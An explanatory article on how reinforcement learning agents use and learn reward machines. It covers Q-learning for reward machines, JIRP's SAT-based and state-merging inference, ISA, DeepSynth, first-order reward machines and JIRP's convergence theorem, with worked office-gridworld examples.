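# Learning reward machines from an agent's own exploration, and how this differs from inverse reinforcement learning

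## What is a reward machine, and what does it mean to learn one?

A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that specifies when a reinforcement learning agent earns a reward. It takes in events such as "got the coffee", changes state as they happen, and outputs a reward at every step. Its states record how far the agent has got with its task. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines as something a person writes and gives to the agent. Learning a reward machine means recovering it from data when nobody has written it.

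### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Researchers usually model its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ, typically a little below 1. At each step, the agent observes the current state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward r(s, a, s′). The agent doesn't know p or r beforehand. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the latest step, not on how the agent reached s.

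A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is the sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

over the rewards of the coming steps. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth step counts for 0.9³, or 0.729, so the agent does better by finishing sooner.

Most of the methods below work with Q-values. The Q-value q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Under an optimal policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

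q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ max q(s′, a′))

The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. An agent that knew these values could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest value.

Q-learning estimates them from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, and after every step it moves one entry part of the way towards a better estimate:

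q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · (r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a))

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. To keep exploring, the agent commonly takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the optimal values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Reward-machine methods rely heavily on Q-learning being "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about the best behaviour from steps taken while following a different one.

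### Why the current cell is not enough

The standard example in this literature is an office gridworld from the 2018 paper. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with a grid of 12 by 9 cells. The agent observes which cell it is in and moves up, down, left or right. Some cells hold a coffee machine, the mail, the office, decorations, or one of four marked places called A to D. In the Coffee task, the agent must go to the coffee machine and then to the office. It gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 at every other step.

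Suppose an agent starts in cell (4,6). It goes left to the coffee machine at (3,6), right to (4,6), down to (4,5), and down to the office at (4,4), where it receives a reward of 1. Another agent starts in the same cell and goes down twice. Its last step is also from (4,5) to (4,4), but it receives 0 because it has no coffee. No function r(s, a, s′) can return both 1 and 0 for the same step. The reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on something that happened earlier.

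The policy has the same problem. The successful agent passes through (4,6) twice, and it should go left on the first visit and down on the second. A policy that takes only the cell as input has to give the same action probabilities both times.

One remedy is to let the policy depend on the whole history, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. With four actions, there are over a million different action sequences of length ten. A simpler remedy is to add a yes-or-no flag for each kind of event, showing whether it has already occurred. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) uses this as a baseline. Flags are enough for the Coffee task but not for another office task in the same paper, where the agent must visit the office, get coffee, go back to the office and finally go to the mail. Once the agent has the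 coffee, the "office" and "coffee" flags are both set, and returning to the office changes neither of them. The agent needs a memory that keeps only the relevant information about the past.

### Labels, machine states and rewards

A reward machine takes events as input, so a labelling function L is needed to map the agent's moves between cells to events. Given a finite set P of event names, the label L(s, a, s′) is the set of events that occur on the step from s to s′. For example, moving left from (4,6) to (3,6) produces the label {coffee}. Most steps produce the empty label {}. The labels have to preserve whatever the reward depends on. If L ignored the coffee machine, no reward machine that takes these labels as input could express the Coffee task.

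A reward machine then consists of five parts:

- a finite set U of machine states
- an initial machine state u₀
- a set F of terminal states, which may be empty if the task never ends
- a transition function δᵤ(u, ℓ), which gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and reads label ℓ
- a reward function δᵣ(u, ℓ), which gives the reward for that step

This is the definition of a "simple" reward machine from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues' *Reward Machines* (2020; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2022). Their general version outputs a reward function of s, a and s′ in each machine state, whereas the simple one outputs a number. They needed the general form for a simulated running robot, which received a small penalty at every step for applying force to its joints. The simple form is enough for the Coffee task and for most work on learning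 reward machines.

The coffee machine needs two ordinary states and a terminal one. In u₀ the agent has no coffee. A label containing "coffee" takes the machine to u₁, and any other label leaves it in u₀. In u₁ the agent has coffee. A label containing "office" takes the machine to the terminal state with a reward of 1, and any other label leaves it in u₁. Every other reward is 0. Here is the machine's run on the successful walk, including the label of the starting cell:

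| Step | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start in (4,6) | {} | stays in u₀ | – |
| left to (3,6) | {coffee} | u₀ to u₁ | 0 |
| right to (4,6) | {} | stays in u₁ | 0 |
| down to (4,5) | {} | stays in u₁ | 0 |
| down to (4,4) | {office} | u₁ to terminal | 1 |

On the walk that goes straight down, the machine reads {}, {} and {office}, never leaves u₀, and outputs nothing but zeros.

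Adding conditions to a task adds transitions to its reward machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues mostly use a stricter Coffee task, whose machine ends the episode without reward if the agent steps on a decoration. Their machine for delivering both coffee and mail has branches because the agent may collect the two in either order.

A reward machine with a single state can represent any Markovian reward. With more states, it can represent a reward that depends on the past, as long as a finite set of regular expressions can tell the relevant histories apart. Regular expressions describe exactly the patterns that finite-state machines recognise, including sequences, loops and either-or conditions. A machine can reward the third cup of coffee by using a state for each cup, but it can't base rewards on a running total with no upper limit, because regular expressions can't express unbounded counting.

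### Making the reward Markovian again

The coffee reward is non-Markovian in the cell s but Markovian in the pair ⟨s, u⟩, where u is the machine state. The label depends only on the current step, and the next machine state and the reward depend only on u and the label. So given ⟨s, u⟩ and the current step, earlier history doesn't affect the reward or the next machine state.

This makes it possible to build an ordinary MDP, the product of environment and machine, whose states are these pairs. Its transition probabilities are

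p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

and its reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Once the machine reaches a terminal state, no more reward follows. As Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, any policy earns the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original task, so an agent that solves the product has solved the task.

In the office, the product has 216 pairs, from 108 cells and two non-terminal machine states. The cell (4,6) now appears twice, once without coffee and once with it, so the conflict over what to do there disappears. With γ = 0.9 and no coffee, going left from (4,6) has an optimal value of 0.729, since the reward arrives on the fourth step. Going down first takes two extra steps and is worth only about 0.59. With coffee, going down is worth 0.9 and going left 0.729.

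Ordinary Q-learning works on the product without modification and keeps its convergence guarantee. Toro Icarte and colleagues use it as their baseline. However, it treats the machine state as just another observation and doesn't use the agent's knowledge of how the machine works.

### Q-learning for reward machines

Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), the algorithm in the 2018 paper, does use it. QRM keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state; write q(s, u, a) for the one that belongs to u. The agent acts on the Q-function of the machine state it is actually in. After each real step from s to s′, though, QRM updates the Q-functions of all the machine states. For each u in U it looks up what the machine would have done with the label ℓ of that step, and applies

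q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α · (δᵣ(u, ℓ) + γ max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)), where u′ = δᵤ(u, ℓ)

If u′ is terminal, the term with γ drops out.

Suppose an agent without coffee moves down from (4,5) into the office. The label is {office} and the real machine state is u₀. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, as in the gridworld experiments in the 2020 paper. Suppose also that the current estimate for this move is 0.2 in u₀ and 0 in u₁, and that the highest estimate for any action from the office cell in u₀ is 0.4.

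- For u₀, the reward is 0 and the machine stays in u₀. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the estimate moves from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.2) = 0.28.
- For u₁, the reward would have been 1 and the task would have ended. The target is 1, and the estimate moves from 0 to 0.5.

The agent has begun to learn where to take coffee before ever carrying any. The next time it walks down from (4,6) to (4,5), with or without coffee, the u₁ estimate for that move rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, provided the other u₁ estimates are still 0. As the agent keeps exploring, the u₁ estimates spread backwards from the office through the grid, so it can use them once it finds the coffee machine.

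Learning from events that did not happen is legitimate here because the machine state has no influence on how the agent moves through the grid. The step from (4,5) to (4,4) has the same probability whether or not the agent holds coffee, so the imagined experience has the right distribution. Toro Icarte and colleagues show in their supplementary material that each QRM update is equivalent to a Q-learning update on the product. QRM therefore converges to an optimal policy in the limit, as long as the Q-functions are tables. Versions that use neural networks lose this guarantee.

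In the 2018 experiments, the agent had to learn four office tasks over 30 independent trials. QRM quickly learned to solve all of them optimally. Plain Q-learning on the product had not found an optimal policy by the end of training. Hierarchical reinforcement learning, which trains a separate sub-policy for each subgoal, learned fast but settled on suboptimal routes, because a sub-policy for "get coffee" heads for the nearest coffee machine even if one slightly further away is on a better route to the office. QRM avoids this because its value for reaching u₁ in a given cell includes the rest of the journey.

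Toro Icarte and colleagues later recast QRM as "counterfactual experiences for reward machines" (CRM), which feeds the imagined steps to any off-policy learner as additional data. The two methods are identical when Q-values are stored in tables. CRM needs less experience than plain Q-learning but more computation, because each step triggers one update per machine state. On a single office task, an average run took 11.9 seconds with CRM and 2.5 seconds with plain Q-learning. The extra computation is worthwhile when experience is harder to get than computing time, as it would be for a physical robot.

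They also used the machine to generate intermediate rewards automatically, by a method called reward shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Shaping sped up CRM and Q-learning in the gridworlds but did not help in the continuous domains.

### Who supplies the structure?

All of this assumes that the agent has the machine, which in 2018 was written by a person. Toro Icarte and colleagues reasonably argued that an artificial agent has no natural sense of reward, so "someone must program those reward functions", and that person may as well show the agent the code. But a programmer can get the reward wrong, for instance by forgetting to penalise a harmful side effect. The researchers acknowledge that reward machines do not in general solve that problem.

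Xu and colleagues object that in many practical situations the agent cannot know the reward function, and that even a known reward function can be hard to encode as a machine. For example, a person can tell whether a car obeyed the rules of the road on its way across town without being able to draw a state diagram of those rules.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) note in *RM-VLM* that reward machines typically require people to engineer both the machine and the labelling function by hand. In their system, a large language model writes the machine from a description of the task in ordinary language, and a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, serves as the labelling function. Someone who knows the task must still describe it. In three test domains, including robotic manipulation, agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents trained with existing reward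 methods based on vision-language models.

The learner usually starts with the event names and a working labelling function, and has to find the machine's states, its transitions and the rewards attached to them. How much it can infer depends on the kind of data it has. An agent that explores for itself sees rewards. In the setting of Xu and colleagues, each episode yields a trace, which is a sequence of labels with the reward received at each step. The walk straight down gives {}, {office} with rewards 0, 0, and the detour gives {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} with rewards 0, 0, 0, 1. These two traces rule out a one-state machine, which would have to output the same reward for {office} both times. A demonstration records what an expert did, without the rewards. Someone watching the same detour sees the expert leave (4,6) to the left and later leave it downwards, and has to infer the expert's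 goal. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses the problem for observed behaviour that is optimal. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) extends it to reward machines, with neither the rewards nor the machine state visible to the learner. A written specification, such as a person's state diagram or a sentence for a language model to translate, gives the structure directly and requires neither exploration nor an expert to watch, but it will be wrong wherever its author misunderstands the task.

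## How does an agent work out a reward machine from the rewards it receives?

The agent starts with a guess at the machine and acts as if the guess were right. When it receives a reward that the machine does not predict, it looks for a new machine that explains that reward. The clearest version of this loop is JIRP ("joint inference of reward machines and policies"), which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2019.

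### The JIRP loop

JIRP maintains a hypothesis machine H, a Q-function for each state of H, and a set X of counterexamples, which is empty at first. In every episode, the agent does the following:

1. It explores with QRM, using H to keep track of its machine state, and records the label and the reward of every step.
2. It runs H on the recorded labels and compares the rewards that H outputs with the ones it received.
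3. If they all match, it keeps H and goes on to the next episode.
4. If any differ, it adds the trace to X. It then looks for a machine with as few states as possible that gives the right rewards on every trace in X. This machine becomes the new H, and the agent starts again with fresh Q-functions.

JIRP makes one small change to QRM. The original QRM takes every reward in its updates from the machine. In JIRP, the agent updates the Q-function of its current machine state with the reward it actually received, and uses H only for the imagined rewards in the other machine states. A wrong H still does harm, because it supplies false imagined rewards and can put the agent in the wrong machine state.

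The inference is "passive", meaning it uses only the traces in X. Unlike query-based learning, it can't request the rewards for other sequences of events. X contains only traces that some hypothesis mispredicted, so a new hypothesis can mispredict a trace that an older one predicted correctly. The agent finds this out when that trace comes up again.

### The loop on the coffee task

Suppose the first hypothesis, H, is a one-state machine that always outputs 0. To keep the traces short, we omit steps with empty labels for now. In most early episodes the agent delivers no coffee and receives only zeros, as H predicts. Eventually the agent happens to visit the coffee machine and then the office. This produces the first counterexample, the trace {coffee}, {office} with rewards 0, 1, where H predicted 0, 0.

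The smallest machine that fits this trace still has only one state. It outputs 0 for {coffee} and 1 for {office}, so it gives a reward for every office visit, with or without coffee. An agent that relies on it will go straight to the office and receive no reward. Acting on the wrong machine therefore produces the second counterexample, {office} with reward 0.

No one-state machine fits both traces, since it would have to give {office} a reward of both 1 and 0. Two states are enough, provided that {coffee} leads from v₀ to v₁ with reward 0, and {office} gives a reward of 0 in v₀ and 1 in v₁. The two traces don't determine anything else, such as what happens after a second cup of coffee, so the agent needs later counterexamples to work out the rest.

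Empty labels make the problem harder. The full label sequences for the two walks through the office gridworld are {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, with rewards 0, 0, 0, 1, and {}, {office}, with rewards 0, 0. A two-state machine that tracks whether the agent has got coffee fits both walks. So does a two-state machine that tracks only whether the number of empty labels so far is even or odd, and gives a reward of 1 at the office when it is even. The machines are the same size, so the agent has no reason yet to prefer the first, which is correct. It can rule out the second by walking into a wall on its way to the office without coffee. The extra step makes the number of empty labels even, but the reward is still 0.

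### Why the agent looks for the smallest machine

Of the machines that reproduce all the rewards in X, the learner looks for one with the fewest states, so it has to treat different histories alike unless the rewards show that they differ. A machine with a separate state for every beginning of every stored trace would also reproduce those rewards, but it would only store them and be no use for predicting the rewards of a new sequence. Xu and colleagues compare the preference for fewer states to Occam's razor.

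Minimality also ensures that the agent eventually settles on one hypothesis. The true machine fits every trace the agent will ever see, so the smallest machine that fits X never has more states than the true one. Each new hypothesis differs from all the earlier ones because it fits the counterexamples that they got wrong. With a fixed set of labels and rewards, there are only finitely many machines up to a given size, so the agent eventually stops finding counterexamples. Xu and colleagues build on this argument to prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy if the episodes are long enough and the agent never stops exploring.

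Finding the smallest machine is hard, however. Deciding whether some machine with at most k states fits the traces in X is NP-complete, which follows from a theorem that E. M. Gold published in 1978. A proposed machine is easy to check by running it on each trace and comparing the rewards, but no known polynomial-time algorithm can decide in every case whether such a machine exists. Trying every machine is feasible only in tiny cases, because there are (kr)^(km) machines with k states, m labels and r possible rewards. That makes 4,096 machines for two states, three labels and two rewards, but 10⁴⁰ for five states, eight labels and two rewards.

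### Using a SAT solver

A SAT solver is a program that takes a formula of propositional logic and searches for true-or-false values of its variables that make the formula true. SAT solvers are still slow in the worst case, but decades of engineering have made them fast on many practical problems. For each number of states k, Xu and colleagues construct a formula that has a solution exactly when some k-state machine fits X. They try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first formula with a solution. The resulting machine is minimal because no machine with fewer states fits X.

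A standard way to write such a formula uses three groups of variables:

- d(p, ℓ, q) means that label ℓ takes the machine from state p to state q.
- o(p, ℓ, r) means that the machine outputs reward r when it reads ℓ in state p.
- x(w, q) means that the machine is in state q after reading the label sequence w. There is one such variable for each state and each beginning of a stored trace.

The formula requires the machine to start in v₀ and to have exactly one next state and exactly one reward for each state and label. Two further rules connect the machine to the data. If x(w, p) and d(p, ℓ, q) are true, then x(wℓ, q) must be true, where wℓ is the sequence w followed by ℓ. If x(w, p) is true and a stored trace has reward r for label ℓ after w, then o(p, ℓ, r) must be true.

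For k = 1, the machine is always in v₀, so the first of the two short coffee traces requires o(v₀, {office}, 1) and the second requires o(v₀, {office}, 0). Only one of these can be true, so the formula has no solution. For k = 2, the solver can put the machine in v₁ after {coffee}. The two office visits then happen in different states, so their requirements no longer conflict. The d and o variables that are true in the solution define the transitions and rewards of the new hypothesis machine.

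### Merging states

Even with good solvers, this approach doesn't scale to large problems. As a faster alternative, Xu and colleagues adapted RPNI ("regular positive negative inference"), a classic algorithm for learning finite-state machines. It starts with a machine that stores everything, then shrinks that machine.

The agent first arranges the stored traces in a tree, with one state for each distinct beginning of a trace. The two short coffee traces give four states: the root, and the states after {coffee}, after {coffee} then {office}, and after {office}. The agent then tries to merge pairs of states and undoes any merge that contradicts a stored reward. Merging the root with the state after {coffee} fails, because the merged state would have to give rewards of both 0 and 1 for {office}. The other two states have no outgoing transitions, so they can both merge with the root. This leaves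 two states, one without coffee and one with it.

Some transitions are still missing because, for example, no trace so far contains two cups of coffee. The algorithm sends all missing transitions to an extra "sink" state with a fixed, arbitrary output. If that output is 0, an agent that steps on the coffee machine twice and then goes to the office will receive a reward of 1 instead of the predicted 0, and the trace becomes another counterexample.

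The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the total length of the stored traces. However, it never undoes a merge that works, so it can produce a machine that fits the traces but is not the smallest one that does. The convergence proof then no longer applies, although Xu and colleagues report that the policies usually still converge to optimal ones in practice.

### Keeping Q-functions when the machine changes

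Throwing away all Q-functions after every counterexample wastes experience, so Xu and colleagues copy them from states in the old machine to equivalent states in the new one. Two states are equivalent if the machines, started from those states, output the same rewards on every possible label sequence. Equivalent states have the same optimal Q-values, so the old estimates are a sensible starting point.

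Suppose the old reward machine has the rule that stepping on a decoration ends the agent's chance of a reward, but applies it only when the agent has coffee. A counterexample leads to a new machine that applies the rule with or without coffee. The state "has coffee" leads only to itself, to success or to failure, and none of these has changed. Its Q-function therefore carries over, and the agent doesn't have to relearn the way from the coffee machine to the office. The state "no coffee" gets a new Q-function. Transfer helps less in tasks that repeat, because every state can lead back to every other, so one change to the machine may leave no equivalent states.

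The agent can also save computation by collecting counterexamples for N episodes before it infers a new machine. Neither this nor the transfer of Q-functions affects the convergence proof.

### The JIRP experiments

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP in 2019 with both of these savings and with RPNI instead of a SAT solver, so their results come from the version without the guarantee. Over ten independent runs, they compared it with Q-learning with event flags and with hierarchical reinforcement learning that used neural networks as sub-policies.

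| Scenario | Episode length | JIRP reached optimal policies within | Both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicle | 100 steps | 100,000 steps | near-zero reward for up to 2 million steps |
| Office, four tasks | 1,000 steps | 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft-style crafting, four tasks | 400 steps | 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimal reward within 600,000 steps |

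In the vehicle scenario, a car has to drive from A to B through a residential area. On an ordinary road it must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection, and on a priority road it must not stop at all. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching B without breaking these rules and 0 otherwise. The reward machine has one state for driving on a priority road, one for driving on an ordinary road, one for having stopped at an intersection, and one for having broken a rule. Flags are of little use here because the "stopped" flag stays on after the first stop, but the car has to stop again at every later intersection on an ordinary road.

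In one typical run, the machine JIRP inferred for the car differed from the one the researchers had in mind. The two machines gave the same rewards on every attainable label sequence, so the difference did not affect the car.

The office and crafting tasks were less predictable because the agent had a 5% chance of slipping to each side. The crafting tasks took place on a 21-by-21 grid. One task was to make a bridge, which required the agent to get wood, then iron, then wood again, and finally use a factory.

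These experiments show that a learned machine can be far better than no machine. They don't show how much worse the agent does when it has to learn the machine, since neither baseline was QRM with the correct machine supplied from the start. The environments were also small, and the agent detected every event perfectly.

### Learning from success and failure

Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents using machines learned by their method, ISA, with agents using handcrafted ones. In several gridworlds and in tasks with continuous states, the agents with learned machines eventually earned about as much reward as the others.

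ISA doesn't look at the rewards when it infers a machine. It needs the labels and two further pieces of information at each step: whether the episode is over, and whether the agent has reached the goal. This divides traces into three types:

- A goal trace ends in success, such as delivering the coffee.
- A dead-end trace ends in failure, such as breaking a decoration.
- An incomplete trace stops before either has happened.

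The machine, which the researchers call a subgoal automaton, has an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure. Once it enters either, it stays there. It fits the data if every goal trace ends in the accepting state, every dead-end trace ends in the rejecting state, and every incomplete trace ends in another state. It becomes a reward machine if entering the accepting state gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. It doesn't cover tasks with several different reward values.

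Each transition has a logical condition on the events. In the strict Coffee task, the machine moves from u₀ to u₁ on "coffee and not office", and from u₁ to the accepting state on "office". A decoration leads to the rejecting state, unless the same cell also contains the event that the agent needs next. Conditions are shorter than lists of labels. The office has eight kinds of event, so there are 256 possible labels, and "coffee and not office" covers 64 of them.

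To find the conditions, ISA uses ILASP, a system for inductive logic programming, which means learning logical rules from examples. ILASP receives three things:

- background rules that describe how any such automaton processes a trace
- a list of all the transitions and conditions that it may use
- the stored traces, each with its type

ILASP returns the smallest set of transitions and conditions that handles every trace correctly. ISA starts with no intermediate states and adds one only when ILASP finds that no solution exists. So the result has the fewest states possible, given a limit κ on the number of separate transitions from one state to another.

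Here is how ISA might learn the simple Coffee task, including the label of the starting cell:

1. The first automaton has no transitions. The agent happens to deliver coffee, which gives the goal trace {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. The smallest solution is an unconditional transition from u₀ to the accepting state.
2. The next episode refutes this immediately, because the automaton accepts before the agent has moved. ILASP adds a condition, for instance "office".
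3. The agent walks to the office without coffee. The automaton accepts, but the task isn't over. ILASP changes the condition to "coffee". This fits the goal trace, since the automaton accepts at the coffee machine and is still in the accepting state when the trace ends.
4. The agent picks up coffee and the automaton accepts too early. No single condition works any more, so ISA adds the state u₁. Further counterexamples lead it to "coffee" for the transition into u₁ and "office" for the one out of it.

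JIRP would have ruled out the automaton in step 3 at once, because its first counterexample includes the reward of 0 at the coffee machine. ISA stores only the type of the whole trace, so it has to learn separately that getting coffee is not enough to succeed. But ISA checks for counterexamples at every step and can correct the machine mid-episode, although each correction resets the Q-functions.

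The search space grows quickly. With |U| states, including the accepting and rejecting ones, and |P| kinds of event, ILASP can choose from (|U| − 2)(|U| − 1)κ transitions and 2|P| times as many conditions. For the Coffee task with κ = 1, there are 6 transitions and 96 conditions. With eight states and κ = 2, there are 84 transitions and 1,344 conditions, and ILASP has to search through combinations of them. Many combinations describe the same automaton with its states numbered differently. For example, three intermediate states can be numbered in six ways. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues reduce the search by allowing only one numbering, which follows the order in which a breadth-first search from u₀ reaches the states.

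Researchers were still building on ISA in October 2026, when Parac and colleagues extended its encoding to handle event detectors that make mistakes.

### When the first reward never comes

JIRP and ISA both depend on luck at first. Until the agent completes the task by accident, a reward machine that always outputs zero fits everything it has seen. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a rope, climb down another ladder and jump over a skull to reach a key, which earns the first 100 points. Opening a door with the key earns another 300. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far.

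*DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by inferring an automaton from the labels alone. Image-recognition software divides the screen into objects, and each step is labelled with the object the character is touching. The automaton describes the order in which the agent has come across the objects, and it can start to grow before the agent has scored any points.

The synthesis algorithm looks for an automaton with one state, then two, and so on, as Xu and colleagues do with their SAT formulas. But without rewards there are no negative examples, and a single state with a loop for every label would fit any trace. DeepSynth therefore rejects any automaton that lets one label follow another if that never happened in the data. To handle long traces, it cuts them into overlapping pieces of three labels and processes each distinct piece only once.

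The agent trains a separate neural network for each state of the automaton. It also receives a small bonus whenever it touches an object for the first time in an episode. This bonus draws it towards new objects, which enlarge the automaton. The agent uses the game's own points only to train the networks.

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, DeepSynth learned to reach the key and open a door, and found a shortcut that skips the first ladder. A hierarchical method with its own exploration bonus needed 2 million steps to find the door, and two methods based on recurrent neural networks needed 100 million and 200 million. Methods that infer reward machines from rewards, including JIRP, scored nothing. DeepSynth also scored nothing without its exploration bonus, so the automaton was not enough by itself.

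Hasanbeig and colleagues also compared DeepSynth with DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, on 22 smaller tasks, and DeepSynth solved all of them. DQN ran out of time on all ten tasks whose automaton needs four or more states, but on none of the other twelve. DQN was as fast as DeepSynth on six of those twelve. An automaton thus seems to help mainly when the task has several stages.

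The three methods need different information:

| Method | What the agent must observe for the inference | What the inferred machine describes |
|---|---|---|
| JIRP | labels and the reward at every step | which rewards follow which events |
| ISA | labels, and whether the episode has ended in success or failure | which events lead to success or failure |
| DeepSynth | labels only | the order in which events occur |

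DeepSynth's automaton can't replace the reward function, because it contains no information about which sequences earn anything.

Later methods infer the reward machine with other tools. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists one that uses integer linear programming and another that fits a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a sequence with unobserved states. The paper focuses on learning from a fixed set of traces, which matters when the agent has few chances to explore.

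### Machines that can refer to "all" and "any"

Some simple tasks need very large reward machines. Suppose the agent must visit every yellow checkpoint, in any order, and then go to an exit. An ordinary reward machine has to keep track of which checkpoints the agent has already visited. There are four possible combinations with two checkpoints and 64 with six. A machine built for six checkpoints also would not work in a room with seven.

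*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with first-order logic, which can express statements about all or some objects of a kind. In a "first-order reward machine", one transition can have the condition "the agent has visited all yellow checkpoints" and another "the agent is at any blue checkpoint". The task of visiting all yellow checkpoints then requires only two states before the final one, however many checkpoints there are.

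An "any" condition depends on the latest label, but an "all" condition depends on several, so the machine keeps a list of the labels it has received since entering its current state. When the list includes every object of the required kind, the machine moves to the next state and clears the list. The policy still needs memory, so it receives a yes-or-no flag for each checkpoint while the agent is collecting them. In the example with six checkpoints, the policy still has to handle up to 64 combinations of flags, but these combinations no longer make the machine harder to infer.

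The learning method is ISA's loop with a longer list of conditions for ILASP to choose from. ILASP can now use "all" and "any" as well as individual events, and it obtains the objects and their properties from the traces. Ardon and colleagues tested it in a gridworld with coloured checkpoints, using 12 random seeds. They measured how long ILASP took to find the correct machine in its final run, with a limit of one hour:

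| Task | Ordinary reward machine | First-order reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| Visit all yellow checkpoints, then the exit | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Visit any green checkpoint except one, avoid lava, then the exit | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Visit any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones and checkpoint 7, then the exit | no correct machine within an hour | 12.8 s |

The ordinary machine for the third task has only two more states than the first-order one, but twice as many transitions. In the second task, both machines have the same number of states and the new method has almost no advantage, so the benefit comes from making the machine smaller.

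A learned machine can also be reused in a new environment. Ardon and colleagues trained a separate neural-network policy for each machine state in an environment with two yellow checkpoints, then moved the machine and the policies to versions with four and six. The machine and the policy for going to the exit needed no change. Only the policy for collecting checkpoints needed more training, and the agents learned much faster than those that started from scratch. When the researchers retrained all the policies instead, the gain with six checkpoints was marginal. A single policy for the whole machine failed to transfer.

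This is good evidence that first-order conditions help with tasks about groups of objects, but it comes from one type of gridworld, with tasks that the researchers chose for this purpose. The labelling function also has to report each object's colour and identity correctly.

### Other extensions

Another way to keep machines small is to let them call each other, like subroutines in a program. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues introduced such hierarchies of reward machines in 2023. The learner infers the simplest machines first, then uses them to build more complex ones. According to Ardon and colleagues, the learner needs to be given each machine's level in the hierarchy in advance. Hierarchies also don't help with "all" and "any" conditions, which can't be split into smaller machines.

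Some researchers have changed the rewards that a machine can output. JIRP requires predicted and received rewards to match exactly, so it fails when rewards contain random noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes two resulting problems. First, the same label sequence may earn 0.9 in one episode and 1.1 in the next, and no ordinary reward machine can output both. Second, even when no two traces conflict, the learner tends to add states to explain the noise, and the machine becomes impractically large. A simple remedy is to repeat each counterexample several times and average the rewards before inferring the machine, but this works only if the agent can reproduce a given label sequence on demand.

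*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) presents a method that infers another variant of reward machine while the agent learns its policy. The agents learned optimal policies in environments with finitely many states and performed well, but not optimally, in those with infinitely many.

Machines with unlimited memory are the furthest from being learnable in this way. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to the finite-state machine, so the machine can reward an agent for, say, delivering exactly as many parcels as it collected, however many that is. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a memory in which the machine can reach only the most recently stored item. This suits nested tasks, such as retracing a path of any length in reverse. In the paper's experiments, the agent received a ready-made pushdown machine. The paper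 leaves automatic construction to future work and suggests deriving the machines from LR(k) grammars, a class of formal grammars that translate easily into machines with a stack.

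## What must the agent explore before its machine can be trusted?

A learned reward machine fits every trace the agent has stored, but it can still be wrong about sequences of events the agent has never tried. Xu and colleagues' convergence theorem for JIRP gives conditions under which all errors that affect the agent's rewards eventually disappear.

### JIRP's convergence theorem

The theorem is about attainable label sequences, which are those that can occur in the given environment. In the office gridworld, {coffee} followed immediately by {office} is not attainable, because no coffee machine is next to the office.

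Write |M| for the number of environment states and |A| for the number of states in the true reward machine. The theorem has three conditions:

- The learner always infers a minimal machine.
- The agent never stops exploring, so in every state it takes each action with at least some small probability.
- Every episode lasts at least 2^(|M|+1) · (|A|+1) − 1 steps.

Then, with probability 1, JIRP eventually infers a machine that gives the same rewards as the true one on every attainable label sequence, and JIRP's policy converges to an optimal policy.

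In the proof, any attainable sequence that fits into an episode has some chance of occurring in each episode, so over infinitely many episodes the agent almost surely tries them all. A wrong hypothesis could go undetected only if all its errors were on sequences longer than an episode. The length condition rules this out, by the standard result that if two finite automata with n₁ and n₂ states differ on any input, they differ on one of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 symbols. To exclude unattainable sequences, Xu and colleagues combine each reward machine with an automaton that tracks the set of cells where the agent could be, given the labels so far. There are up to 2^|M| such sets, which is why the bound grows exponentially.

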